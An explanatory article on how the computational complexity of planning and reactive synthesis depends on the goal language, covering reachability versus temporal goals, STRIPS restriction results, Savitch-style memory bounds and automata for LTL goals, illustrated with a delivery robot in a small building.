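# How the Computational Cost of Planning and Synthesis Grows with the Goal Language

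## How the difficulty of planning is measured

Automated planning, a branch of computer science, studies how to compute a course of action from a description of a world, a starting situation and a goal. Formal verification studies whether a program or circuit meets its specification. Reactive synthesis, a part of formal verification, builds the program from the specification. Researchers in both fields measure difficulty with computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input.

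The goal is part of that input. A planner that accepts only goals of the form "get to this place" solves an easier problem than one that must carry out any instruction about the whole future course of events, whatever other people do. No algorithm can make the second problem as easy as the first. Explaining why requires an example world, a way of measuring its size, and a little logic.

### A robot in a small building

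A delivery robot works on a floor with a hall, room A, room B and a charger room. Open archways join A and B to the hall, and two doors, east and west, join the charger room to the hall. Six yes-or-no facts describe any moment: whether the robot is in each of the four places, and whether each of the two doors is open. A *state* assigns yes or no to all six facts. An *action* changes the state, but is possible only if certain facts hold beforehand. For example, the robot can enter the charger room by the east door only if it is in the hall and the east door is open. Afterwards, it is in the charger room. The robot can also wait.

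Its owners might ask for any of these:

- Reach room B.
- Visit room A before room B (to collect a parcel in A, say).
- Keep returning to the charger, forever.
- Keep returning to the charger forever, whatever people do with the doors.

"Reach room B" is a *reachability goal*, which the robot meets by arriving in B, whatever happened on the way. "Visit room A before room B" is a *temporal goal*, which depends on the whole sequence of states, so two runs can both end in B and only one of them meet the goal. "Keep returning to the charger forever" is also a temporal goal, and only a run that never ends can meet it.

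Once people can open and shut the doors, a fixed list of moves fails the first time somebody shuts the east door at the wrong moment. The robot needs a rule that responds to what it sees. If people may shut both doors and leave them shut, no rule works, and the owners' goal cannot be met. If the building's regulations keep at least one of the two doors open at every moment, the robot can use the east door when it is open and the west door otherwise.

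De Giacomo and Rubin give the usual formal version in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals* (2018). In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, the agent always sees the current state, but an action may have several possible outcomes. A domain consists of facts, actions, an initial state, the actions that each state permits, and the states that may follow each action. At every step the agent picks a permitted action and the environment picks one of its outcomes. The resulting sequence of states, finite or infinite, is a *trace* (De Giacomo and Rubin also include the actions). A *strategy* is a function from the states seen so far to the next action, and the agent stops where the function is undefined. A plan in the everyday sense is a fixed list of actions, which is a strategy whose choices don't depend on which states the agent sees. Such a plan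 suffices when every action has exactly one outcome.

The function takes the whole history as its argument because the current state may not contain enough information. With the A-before-B goal, a robot in the hall should go to A if it has not been there and to B if it has, but the six facts are the same in both cases.

A *goal language* is the set of goal descriptions that a planner accepts, together with the rules for what counts as meeting each one. For a given goal language, the basic problem is to decide whether a plan exists for a given world, starting state and goal. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, call this problem *plan existence*. Its yes-or-no form suits complexity theory, and it is also relevant to a robot that works out only its next move. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*, points out that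 an agent can choose a correct next action exactly when a complete plan exists, so in the worst case deciding one move at a time is no easier than writing out a full plan in advance.

### Short descriptions of large worlds

Six facts allow 2⁶ = 64 assignments, only 16 of which make sense here, because the robot is in exactly one of four places and the doors have four combined settings. Adding a seventh fact, whether the robot is carrying a parcel, doubles both numbers. In general, *n* yes-or-no facts allow 2ⁿ assignments. A hospital wing described by 300 facts has about 10⁹⁰ assignments, too many to list.

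There are two ways to describe a world to a planner. An *explicit* description lists every state and every step from one state to another. A *compact* description lists only the facts and the actions, and leaves the planner to work out the states. Rintanen illustrates the difference with the blocks world, a standard toy problem in which a hand restacks blocks on a table. Nine blocks can stand in 4,596,553 different arrangements. A list of every concrete move ("take block 3 off block 5 and put it on block 8") has 648 entries for nine blocks, and its length grows roughly with the cube of the number of blocks. Using variables in the moves ("take any clear block *b* off *s* and put it on any clear *t*") reduces the list to three entries for any number of blocks.

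Complexity theory measures the time and memory a problem takes relative to the length of the input, so the same problem can count as easy or hard depending on how it is described. The simplest way to decide whether the robot can reach B is to mark the starting state, then repeatedly mark every state one action away from a marked state until no new ones turn up. Given an explicit map, this takes time roughly proportional to the length of the map, which counts as easy. Given a compact description with *n* facts, the same procedure may have to mark 2ⁿ states, which is exponential in *n* and counts as hard. For the same building, the running time in seconds is the same in both cases, but the compact description is a shorter input.

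Rintanen measures the time for the same graph search against the three kinds of description. It is linear in the size of the graph, exponential in the length of a list of concrete moves and, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of a list of moves with variables. He notes that, for many graph problems, theorists have shown that a short description does not guarantee enough regularity for a planner to exploit in the worst case. De Giacomo and Rubin follow the common practice in planning and measure the size of a world by its number of facts, which is the logarithm of its number of states.

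### Complexity classes

The *worst-case complexity* of an algorithm is the most time or memory it uses on any input of a given length. An algorithm may finish quickly on nearly every input that arises in practice and still have a very bad worst case. Rintanen observes that these bounds apply to particular algorithms, so a bad bound may only mean that the algorithm is a poor one. To measure the difficulty of a problem itself, theorists classify problems by the time or memory that the best possible algorithm needs. In the table, *n* is the length of the input and *k* is any fixed number.

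| Class | Yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can settle within |
|---|---|
| P | time nᵏ ("polynomial time") |
| NP | time nᵏ, if someone supplies a short proof of each "yes" for it to check |
| PSPACE | memory nᵏ, with no limit on time |
| EXPTIME | time 2 to the power nᵏ |
| EXPSPACE | memory 2 to the power nᵏ |
| 2EXPTIME | time 2 to the power (2 to the power nᵏ) |

The gaps between the rows grow quickly with *n*. For *n* = 10, n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

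*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, illustrates the class NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all groups of 300. But a computer can quickly check whether a given group qualifies by looking up its 44,850 pairs.

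Each class in the table contains the one above it. A problem in P is in NP because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine can try every possible short proof in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine with *m* bits of memory has only about 2ᵐ configurations. If it repeats one, it will loop forever, so a machine that halts must do so within exponential time. EXPTIME lies inside EXPSPACE because a machine that runs for exponential time can write to at most exponentially many memory cells. EXPSPACE lies inside 2EXPTIME by the same argument as for PSPACE, since a machine with exponential memory has at most doubly exponentially many configurations.

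To establish exactly how difficult a problem is, theorists compare it with others by transforming one problem into another. Rintanen's example transforms map colouring, in which each country must be red, green or blue and no two neighbours may match, into a problem of satisfying logical conditions. Each country has three yes-or-no variables, one per colour. For each country, one condition requires at least one of its variables to be true. For each pair of neighbours and each colour, another condition requires that the two matching variables are not both true. A legal colouring exists exactly when all the conditions can hold at once, and writing them out takes only polynomial time. A fast method for satisfying conditions would therefore give a fast method for colouring maps, so if colouring is difficult, satisfying conditions is too.

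A problem is *hard* for a class when every problem in the class can be transformed into it in this way, and *complete* for the class when it also belongs to the class. Hardness sets a lower limit on a problem's difficulty and membership sets an upper limit, so completeness gives both. Deciding whether a plan exists for a reachability goal, in a predictable world with a compact description, is PSPACE-complete. At the far end of the range, reactive synthesis from temporal specifications is 2EXPTIME-complete.

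How much a completeness result shows about a problem's difficulty depends on whether the complexity classes differ, which is unknown for several pairs. The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that P differs from EXPTIME and that EXPTIME differs from 2EXPTIME. The proof uses the following problem: given the text of a program, run the program on that text for an exponential number of steps and, if it finishes, return the opposite of its answer. An exponential-time machine can solve this problem, but a polynomial-time program cannot, because on its own text (padded, if necessary, so that the program finishes within the allowed steps) it would have to return the opposite of its own answer. A similar theorem about memory shows that PSPACE differs from EXPSPACE.

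Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, although nearly all specialists believe both. P does differ from EXPTIME, so at least one class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody knows which. Helmert and Röger therefore conclude that planning for reachability goals has no polynomial algorithm unless P = PSPACE. EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial algorithm, and this result needs no such condition. Rintanen calls the first kind of problem "presumably intractable" and the second "provably intractable".

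Recent news has not changed these boundaries. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms in October 2026 that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the worst-case time to solve one NP-complete problem must grow. Outside researchers were still examining the claims in November. Even if the claims are right, P versus NP remains open, and the proved separations do not depend on the hypothesis.

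### Writing goals about a whole trace

A reachability goal can be written as a list of facts. For temporal goals, planners mostly use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which combines ordinary statements about a single moment with operators that refer to later moments.

| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next moment |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later moment |
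| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later moment |
| p U q ("until") | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |

"Reach room B" becomes F inB, and *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) likewise treats planning for reachability goals as planning for a formula F Goal. "A before B" becomes (¬inB U inA) ∧ F inB, which means the robot stays out of B until it is in A and eventually reaches B. "Return to the charger forever" becomes G F charger, which means that at every moment the robot is at the charger or will be there later.

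Adding "whatever people do with the doors" to the goal leaves the formula as G F charger but changes the test of success. In a predictable world, the robot needs one trace that satisfies the formula, but in a world with other people, every trace its strategy might produce must satisfy it. A goal can therefore become harder to plan for without any change to its formula. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* uses a separate formula for what the environment may do. The regulation about the two doors would go there, as G (eastOpen ∨ westOpen).

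LTL describes infinite traces. Most errands end, so planners often use LTLf for them, which has the same syntax but applies to finite traces. A formula can mean something quite different on a finite trace. For example, G F charger then requires only that the robot is at the charger at the last moment, because there is no later moment for the visit. LTLf therefore cannot express a requirement that something go on forever.

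### Automata

Algorithms for temporal goals usually translate the formula into a *finite automaton*, a device with a finite set of internal states that processes a trace one moment at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. In a *deterministic* automaton (DFA), the current internal state and the next input determine the next internal state. A *nondeterministic* automaton (NFA) may have several possible next states, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance.

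An NFA can be much smaller than a DFA for the same goal. For the goal "at the charger exactly ten moments before the end", an NFA needs 12 internal states. It stays in the first state and, at each visit to the charger, starts a branch in case that visit is the one ten moments before the end. The other eleven states register the visit and count the ten moments after it. A DFA cannot branch, so it has to record at which of the latest eleven moments the robot was at the charger, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 internal states. The standard way of turning an NFA into a DFA, the *subset construction*, makes one DFA state out of each set of NFA states that the branches could occupy, so *m* states can become 2ᵐ.

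De Giacomo and Rubin combine the two steps that turn an LTLf formula into a DFA. The formula has an NFA at most exponentially larger than itself, and converting the NFA to a DFA, called *determinization*, can add a second exponential. A planner facing an unpredictable world cannot simply use the NFA, because choosing the right branch may require knowing the future, and a strategy can depend only on the past. The second exponential increase is a worst case, and they note that in many cases the DFA is no larger than the NFA.

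### Two inputs, two costs

A planning problem consists of a world and a goal, and a single complexity class for the pair doesn't show how much each contributes to the difficulty. De Giacomo and Rubin criticize earlier results for not separating the two, even though domains are typically large and goals typically small. *Domain complexity* is how the required computation grows with the description of the world while the goal stays fixed, for example when a hospital adds wings but its robot's errand stays the same. *Goal complexity* is how the computation grows with the goal while the world stays fixed.

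Complexity in the domain and complexity in the goal can differ widely. For FOND planning, De Giacomo and Rubin find that LTLf goals are EXPTIME-complete in the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the goal. For reachability goals, the domain complexity is the same, but the goal complexity falls to polynomial because the planner only has to check whether a plain condition holds in a state. When goals are short and the domain is large, as with short errands in a large building, the domain complexity is mostly what matters.

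Planning theorists usually fix a goal language and then ask how much computation planning for it requires. The alignment researcher John Wentworth instead starts with what he calls general-purpose search, a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. He does not require the process to handle every goal with a short description, which he notes would be NP-hard. His "fairly broad range" is a goal language without precise limits. Results in planning theory make it possible to set those limits in different places and ask how much more computation a broader language requires.

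## Reaching a goal state in a predictable world

In the simplest goal language in common use, a goal is just a list of facts that must hold at the end, such as "the robot is in room B and has the parcel". Classical planning combines such goals with the assumptions that every action has exactly one outcome and that only the planner's actions change the world. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists in this setting is PSPACE-complete, even under severe restrictions on the actions.

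### The STRIPS formalism

STRIPS is short for the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. Its notation outlived the program. In the form that *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) uses, a propositional STRIPS task has four parts:

- a finite set F of facts,
- an initial state I, which is the set of facts true at the start,
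- a finite set A of actions (Bylander calls them operators),
- a goal G, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and every other fact is false. Each action *a* has a precondition pre(*a*), an add list add(*a*) and a delete list del(*a*). The action is possible in state *s* if *s* contains all of pre(*a*). It removes the facts in del(*a*), then adds those in add(*a*), which gives the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan solves the task if its actions are possible one after another from I and end in a state that contains G.

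For the delivery robot, entering the charger room by the east door has the precondition {inHall, eastOpen}, the add list {inCharger} and the delete list {inHall}. The door stays open afterwards because eastOpen is in neither list.

Bylander also allows preconditions and goals that require a fact to be false. A planner without this feature can get the same effect by adding a fact such as eastShut, which always has the opposite value to eastOpen, and having every action that changes one also change the other. The general theorem is therefore the same with or without the feature. The feature does matter when the number of preconditions or effects is limited, because the extra facts count toward the limit.

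### Polynomial memory is enough

With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, since removing the actions between the two visits would give a shorter plan. A shortest plan therefore has fewer than 2ⁿ actions.

A nondeterministic machine can decide whether a plan exists by keeping the current state and a step counter in memory. At each step it guesses an action, checks the precondition and overwrites the state with the next one. It accepts when the goal holds and rejects after 2ⁿ steps. The state takes *n* bits and the counter about *n* more. The plan may be exponentially long, but the machine never has to write it down.

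Real machines cannot guess, but by Savitch's theorem they need at most about the square of the memory that a guessing machine uses. To decide whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state S₁ to state S₂, the procedure Bylander describes tries every possible halfway state S₃ in turn. For each one, it calls itself to check whether at most N/2 steps lead from S₁ to S₃, and then whether at most N/2 steps lead from S₃ to S₂, reusing the memory of the first check for the second. When N reaches 1, it checks whether the two states are equal or a single action connects them.

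Halving N = 2ⁿ repeatedly takes *n* levels, and each level stores about three states. For the hospital wing with 300 facts, that is about 300 levels × 3 states × 300 bits per state = 270,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes, although the wing has about 10⁹⁰ states. The running time is enormous, because each level may have to try all 2³⁰⁰ halfway states.

### Why nothing in PSPACE is harder

The other half of the theorem requires turning any problem in PSPACE into a planning task. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and a control state from a fixed list. Its program is a table of rules of the form "in control state *q*, reading symbol *a*, write *a*′, move one cell left or right, and switch to control state *q*′". For every problem in PSPACE, some Turing machine answers it using a number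 of cells polynomial in the length of the input.

Helmert and Röger present the construction compactly. The planning task has one fact for each control state ("the machine is in *q*"), one for each cell ("the head is over cell *i*") and one for each pair of cell and symbol ("cell *i* holds *a*"). The initial state describes the machine about to start, with the input written on its tape and blanks elsewhere. For every rule and every cell there is one operator:

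- precondition: the machine is in *q*, the head is over cell *i*, cell *i* holds *a*;
- delete list: those same three facts;
- add list: the machine is in *q*′, the head is over the neighbouring cell, cell *i* holds *a*′.

The goal is the single fact "the machine is in the accepting state", and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A machine with 20 control states, 3 symbols and 1,000 tape cells becomes a planning task with 4,020 facts and at most 60,000 operators. The task's size grows only polynomially with the size of the machine and its tape, so a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a plan exists would give one for every problem in PSPACE.

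In every reachable state of such a task, the machine is in one control state and its head is over one cell containing one symbol, so at most one operator is applicable. The planner therefore has no choices to make, but deciding from a short description of such a process whether it ever reaches the goal is already PSPACE-hard.

Bylander's construction splits each operator into three. The first combines the control state and the symbol under the head into a single temporary fact, the second changes the symbol, and the third moves the head and removes the temporary fact. Each needs at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two effects. Classical planning therefore stays PSPACE-complete even when every operator is this small. The robot's action of entering the charger room by the east door is also this size.

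### A counter with a one-fact goal

A binary counter shows how much work a short goal can take. The world has *n* facts, one for each bit of a number, and all start at 0. Each bit has one operator. Operator *k* is possible when bit *k* is 0 and all lower bits are 1. It sets bit *k* to 1 and the lower bits to 0, which adds 1 to the number. The goal is that the top bit is 1.

With three bits, the only possible run is 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, which takes four steps. With *n* bits, it takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps. For *n* = 30, that is 536,870,912 steps, or about 17 years at one step per second. The run is this long even though the task has only 30 facts and 30 operators, and half of all settings of the 30 bits satisfy its one-fact goal.

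Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013), in *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning*, built a similar family of tasks in which every operator changes only one fact. The plan must go through every combination of values of *n* variables, the goal is again a single fact, and the shortest plan has 16·2ⁿ − 10*n* − 16 steps. Of the planning programs they tried, the best, LAMA 2011, solved the tasks only up to *n* = 4, where the plan has 200 steps. They attribute the difficulty to the large number of dead ends, states from which no plan reaches the goal. The counter has no dead ends, so a program that keeps taking the only possible action would eventually reach the goal.

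A long plan does not by itself make a task hard to solve. *The Complexity of Planning Problems with Simple Causal Graphs*, by Giménez and Jonsson, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of tasks whose shortest plans can be exponentially long. The algorithm writes plans using macros, which are named sequences of actions that later sequences can reuse. Macros work for the counter too. Let C₁ be operator 1, and let Cₖ be Cₖ₋₁, then operator *k*, then Cₖ₋₁ again. Cₖ takes the lowest *k* bits from all 0 to all 1. The full plan for thirty bits is C₂₉ followed by operator 30, so thirty short lines describe more than half a billion steps. Such a shorthand is unlikely to exist for planning tasks in general, as Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) note in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, citing their own negative results on compressing plans.

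### The world causes the difficulty

In the Turing machine construction and in the counter, the goal is a single fact, and all the difficulty comes from how the world changes. A longer goal usually doesn't make planning harder. Bylander points out that one can add an operator whose preconditions are all the goal facts and whose only effect is a new fact, the "supergoal". The planner's task is then equally hard, but its goal is only one fact.

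Once a planner has listed the reachable states of a fixed world, it only has to check each new goal against that list. The size of the list does not depend on the goal, however complex the goal is.

A more concise description of the world, however, makes planning harder even when the goal language stays the same. Helmert and Röger report that plan existence becomes EXPSPACE-complete when operators may contain variables ("move any block from any place to any other"). Bylander found a comparable effect when he added rules that infer further facts after each action. With simple if-then rules, planning is PSPACE-complete even for operators that have no preconditions and add one fact each.

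### Which restrictions make planning easier

The difficulty comes from the world, so Bylander asked which limits on the operators would remove it. The table gives the results for plan existence. A positive precondition requires a fact to be true, and an effect adds or deletes one fact.

| Limit on every operator | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| Two positive preconditions, two effects | PSPACE-complete |
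| One precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Two preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, one effect | NP-hard, exact class unknown |
| Effects only add facts | NP-complete |
| One precondition, one effect, which adds a fact | NP-complete |
| Only positive preconditions, effects only add facts | Polynomial |
| Only positive preconditions, one effect | Polynomial |
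| No preconditions | Polynomial |
| One precondition, any number of effects, and at most *g* facts in the goal, for a fixed number *g* | Polynomial |

The row for two preconditions and one effect comes from Jonsson and colleagues. Bylander had shown that planning is PSPACE-complete when operators have one effect and any number of preconditions. He conjectured that a fixed limit on preconditions would place the problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes between NP and PSPACE, at a level that depends on the limit. Jonsson and colleagues showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even with a limit of two.

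When operators can only add facts, every useful action makes at least one new fact true, so no plan needs more than *n* actions. Such a plan can serve as the short proof that NP requires. The problem is still hard, because adding a fact can permanently block an action that needs the fact to be false. Bylander uses this to encode the satisfaction of logical conditions, the problem into which map colouring was transformed above. For each variable, the planner can add "true" only while "false" is absent, and "false" only while "true" is absent, so each choice is final. Further operators mark a condition as satisfied once a choice satisfies it, and the goal is to have every condition marked.

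If operators have only positive preconditions and one effect each, the planner can reorder any plan so that all additions come before all deletions. When a plan deletes one fact and then adds a different one in the next step, the planner can swap the two actions, because keeping a fact true longer cannot block an action that only needs facts to be true. If both actions concern the same fact, the planner can drop the deletion. The planner then has to find only one suitable state between the additions and the deletions. The blocks world fits this pattern if its facts have the form "block *i* is not on block *j*". Putting every block on the table makes all of these facts true, and building the required stacks makes some of them false again.

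When operators have no preconditions, the planner can work backwards. It picks an operator that undoes none of the goal facts, puts it last in the plan, crosses off the facts it achieves, and repeats with the rest.

The last row is the only case in Bylander's map where the size of the goal matters. If every operator has at most one precondition, a planner working backwards from *g* required facts never has to track more than *g* of them, since each operator replaces what it achieves with at most one new requirement. With 300 facts and a goal of three, there are 35,640,800 sets to consider, which a computer can search quickly. If the goal may be of any length, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because a long goal can enforce what the missing preconditions would have enforced. In Bylander's proof, an operator used at the wrong moment deletes two facts and adds only one. The goal requires as many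 facts as were true at the start, and no operator ever increases the number, so the goal cannot be reached after a single misuse. The supergoal trick cannot shorten the goal here, because it needs an operator with many preconditions.

All the polynomial cases except the one that limits the goal become NP-complete if the question is whether a plan with at most *k* steps exists.

Few practical worlds satisfy these limits. Bylander notes that operators in any interesting domain need several preconditions and both positive and negative effects. He concludes that a general-purpose planner restricted enough to guarantee polynomial time would no longer be general-purpose.

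### One precondition and one effect

The exact complexity class of planning is still unknown when each operator has one precondition and one effect, either of which may be positive or negative. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, approach this question by studying plan length. If the shortest plans are always polynomial in the number of facts, the problem is in NP and therefore NP-complete. If some shortest plans are exponentially long, the problem could still be in NP, because there might be another kind of short proof that a plan exists.

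They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical conditions, to find how long the shortest plan for such a task can be. With five facts, the maximum is 29 actions, which visit 30 of the 32 states. With six facts, it is 39 actions, which visit 40 of the 64 states, and proving that no task needs more took about two weeks on one processor core. With seven facts, they found a task whose shortest plan has 50 actions but could not show that this is the maximum. Among the families of tasks that Edelkamp and Jonsson had designed earlier, the one with the longest shortest plans needs 176 actions for 16 facts, in a world of 65,536 states, and its plan length grows roughly quadratically with the number of facts.

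These figures suggest NP-completeness, but they cover only very small worlds and a few hand-made families. Edelkamp and colleagues prove much less for large worlds. Under a mild condition on the operators, with 16 or more facts, a shortest plan visits at most three quarters of the states, so its length could still be exponential. They also gave their partial results to the language model DeepSeek and asked it to finish the proof. It returned an argument that plans never need more than about *n*³ steps, which they rejected because one of its statements is false for their own example with four facts.

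The goals in their tasks specify a value for every fact. According to the last row of Bylander's table, planning with the same operators is easy when the number of facts in the goal is fixed, so the question is open only for long goals.

### Long plans and hard steps

Bäckström and Jonsson argue that PSPACE-completeness is too coarse a measure for planning, because most planning benchmarks are NP-complete or easier, while almost every planning language is PSPACE-complete or harder.

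To show how coarse the PSPACE-complete label is, they consider a generalized form of STRIPS in which an action's precondition and effect can be arbitrary functions of the state. They sort planning languages by how hard it is to check a single step. If checking a step takes polynomial time, as in ordinary STRIPS, plan existence is PSPACE-complete. It is still only PSPACE-complete if checking a step is itself PSPACE-complete, so that one action could amount to solving a whole planning task. This follows from the membership argument above, because a machine with polynomial memory and unlimited time can spend as long as it needs on each step. The label therefore covers tasks like the counter, which have very long plans of trivial steps, as well as tasks with short plans whose individual steps are extremely hard.

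To take the plan's length out of the comparison, they ask whether a plan with at most ℓ steps exists, and write ℓ in unary, as a row of ℓ ones. Complexity theorists usually avoid this technique, called padding, because it makes the input longer and the problem look easier. For the thirty-bit counter, the number 536,870,912 takes 30 digits in binary but 536,870,912 ones in unary. A program that runs the counter takes time exponential in the length of the ordinary input, but polynomial in the length of the padded one.

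Planning in ordinary STRIPS is NP-complete when inputs are padded. The padding keeps the plan's length polynomial in the input size, so a nondeterministic machine can guess a plan and check it step by step in polynomial time. If steps are harder to check, padded planning moves to a higher complexity class. For planning languages whose steps involve timing constraints, checking a step is typically NP-complete, which puts padded planning one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. PDDL, the standard input language for planning programs, allows preconditions that alternate "for every" and "there is" any number of times, so it contains fragments at every level.

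Padding doesn't make any task quicker to solve, and the counter still needs half a billion steps. It measures the work against the length of the plan instead of the length of the task description. This is informative only if a user would accept a plan that long. Bäckström and Jonsson defend the choice by arguing that anyone who wants an exponentially long plan must set aside the memory for it anyway.

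Short plans can also be hard to find. With 1,000 operators, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten actions. *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues, 2013) treats the maximum number of steps, *k*, separately from the size of the task and shows that the general problem is W[2]-complete. This is strong evidence that no algorithm can confine the exponential part of its running time to *k*.

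The difference between NP and PSPACE is even less clear in estimates of actual running time. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, by Bäckström and Jonsson, describes two families of planning tasks, one NP-complete and the other PSPACE-complete, with the same upper and lower limits on running time. It also shows that, when the number of actions is polynomial in the number *v* of facts, planning takes a little more than 2ᵛ steps at worst, about the same as trying every assignment in a satisfaction problem with *v* variables. The lower limits assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and would no longer be supported if the refutations claimed in October 2026 hold up.

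## Temporal goals in a predictable world

When every action has exactly one outcome, planning for temporal goals is in the same complexity class as planning for reachability goals. A reachability goal such as "reach room B" restricts only the last state of a run, while a temporal goal such as "visit room A before room B" restricts the whole run. The complexity class is the same even though a world has far more possible runs than states. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) report in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* that plan existence in deterministic domains is PSPACE-complete for both reachability goals and LTLf goals. It is also PSPACE-complete for LTL goals on infinite traces.

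The lower bound holds because F Goal is a reachability goal, so planning for temporal goals is at least as hard as planning for reachability goals. Proving the upper bound requires an algorithm that handles any temporal formula in polynomial memory.

### Turning a formula into obligations

For a reachability goal, the guessing machine of the previous section stores only the current state and a step counter. For a temporal goal, it also needs information about the past, and it is enough to store the parts of the formula that the rest of the run must still satisfy.

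Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search*, build automata for finite traces from identities that split a formula into a demand on the present moment and a demand on the next one:

- p U q is equivalent to q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q)). Either q holds now and the obligation is met, or p holds now and the same obligation passes to the next moment.
- F q is equivalent to q ∨ X F q.
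- G p requires that p holds now and that G p passes to the next moment, unless the trace ends here.

Each state of the automaton is a set of open obligations. The automaton is nondeterministic because it may take either option in an identity when both are possible. It accepts a finite trace if no "until" or "eventually" is still open at the end. A formula with *m* temporal parts gives up to 2ᵐ sets, so the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

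The planner never has to build this automaton. The guessing machine stores only the current state of the world, which takes *n* bits, and the current set of obligations, which takes *m* bits, one for each part. At each step it guesses an action, works out the next state, guesses which obligations to meet now and which to carry over to the next step, and checks that these choices satisfy the identities. It accepts if it can stop with every "until" and "eventually" fulfilled.

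The pairs of world state and automaton state form a graph called the *product*. A shortest successful run never visits the same pair twice, so the machine can stop after 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ steps, and counting them takes about *n* + *m* bits. Savitch's theorem again removes the guessing. For the hospital wing with 300 facts and a goal with 20 temporal parts, the same calculation as before gives 320 levels × 3 pairs × 320 bits, or about 38 kilobytes, compared with 34 for the reachability goal.

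Formal verification also searches such products. A model checker tests whether a system meets its specification by looking for a run that violates it, which amounts to planning for the negated formula. In *Emptiness of Linear Weak Alternating Automata*, Merz and Sezgin (2003) name two ingredients of this approach, a translation from logic to automata and an algorithm for checking whether an automaton accepts nothing. If the product accepts nothing, no run violates the specification.

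### A before B, and never C

Suppose the robot must visit A before B and never enter the charger room, C. The formula is (¬inB U inA) ∧ F inB ∧ G ¬inC. Its three parts mean "A first", "reach B" and "avoid C".

Both restrictions are common enough to have names in DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. De Giacomo and colleagues translate its "precedence" template as (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b and its "absence" template as ¬F a. Precedence permits runs in which b never happens, so owners who want the robot to reach B must require that separately, here with F inB.

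Three obligations allow eight sets of open obligations, but only three of those sets occur. "Avoid C" stays open until the end, which rules out four sets. The set where only "reach B" has been met is also ruled out, because a robot that reaches B while "A first" is open has already failed. The table shows which set the automaton can move to, depending on where the robot is.

| Open obligations | Hall | A | B | C |
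|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A first, reach B, avoid C | 1 | 1 or 2 | fails | fails |
| 2: reach B, avoid C | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | fails |
| 3: avoid C | 3 | 3 | 3 | fails |

The automaton accepts if the trace ends in set 3.

The six facts about the building and the three obligations take nine bits, which allow 2⁹ = 512 pairs of a fact assignment and an obligation set. Only 16 of the 64 fact assignments make sense, and only three obligation sets occur, which leaves 16 × 3 = 48 pairs. If nobody touches the doors, they keep their initial setting, and only 4 places × 3 sets = 12 pairs remain. Eight of these are reachable from the hall. Of the other four, three have the robot in C and one has it in B with "A first" still open.

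A successful run starts in the hall with set 1. The robot moves to A and the automaton moves to set 2. The robot then returns to the hall and goes to B, and the automaton moves to set 3. This plan has three actions and visits four pairs.

The machine may also guess badly. In A, it may leave "A first" open and stay in set 1, and then it can succeed only by spending another moment in A. Bad guesses are harmless because a nondeterministic machine accepts if any sequence of guesses succeeds.

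### Why guessing is safe

Sometimes the right guess depends on what happens later. Take the goal "be in A at some moment, and in B exactly ten moments after that". The robot may pass through A several times, and before the robot gets to B, the automaton has to guess which of those visits counts.

In a predictable world, each plan produces a single trace, and the planner chooses all of it. The planner can guess that a particular visit to A is the one that counts, then choose the next ten moves to make the guess correct. If someone else controlled the doors, they could shut one after the guess and make it wrong, so an unpredictable world requires a deterministic automaton.

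A deterministic automaton needs far more states here than a nondeterministic one, as with the goal of being at the charger ten moments before the end. Baier and McIlraith point out this problem in an earlier translation by Stephen Cresswell and Alexandra Coddington, which used deterministic automata and could grow exponentially even for simple goals of this form.

### Goals without an end

"Keep returning to the charger forever" describes an infinite trace, which has no last moment at which to check for open obligations. A planner could postpone "reach B" forever, and each step would be legal although the robot never reached B. Algorithms for LTL therefore use *Büchi automata*, which have some marked states and accept an infinite trace if a run on it passes through marked states infinitely often. Two states are enough for G F charger. The automaton enters the marked state whenever the robot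 is at the charger and the other whenever it is elsewhere.

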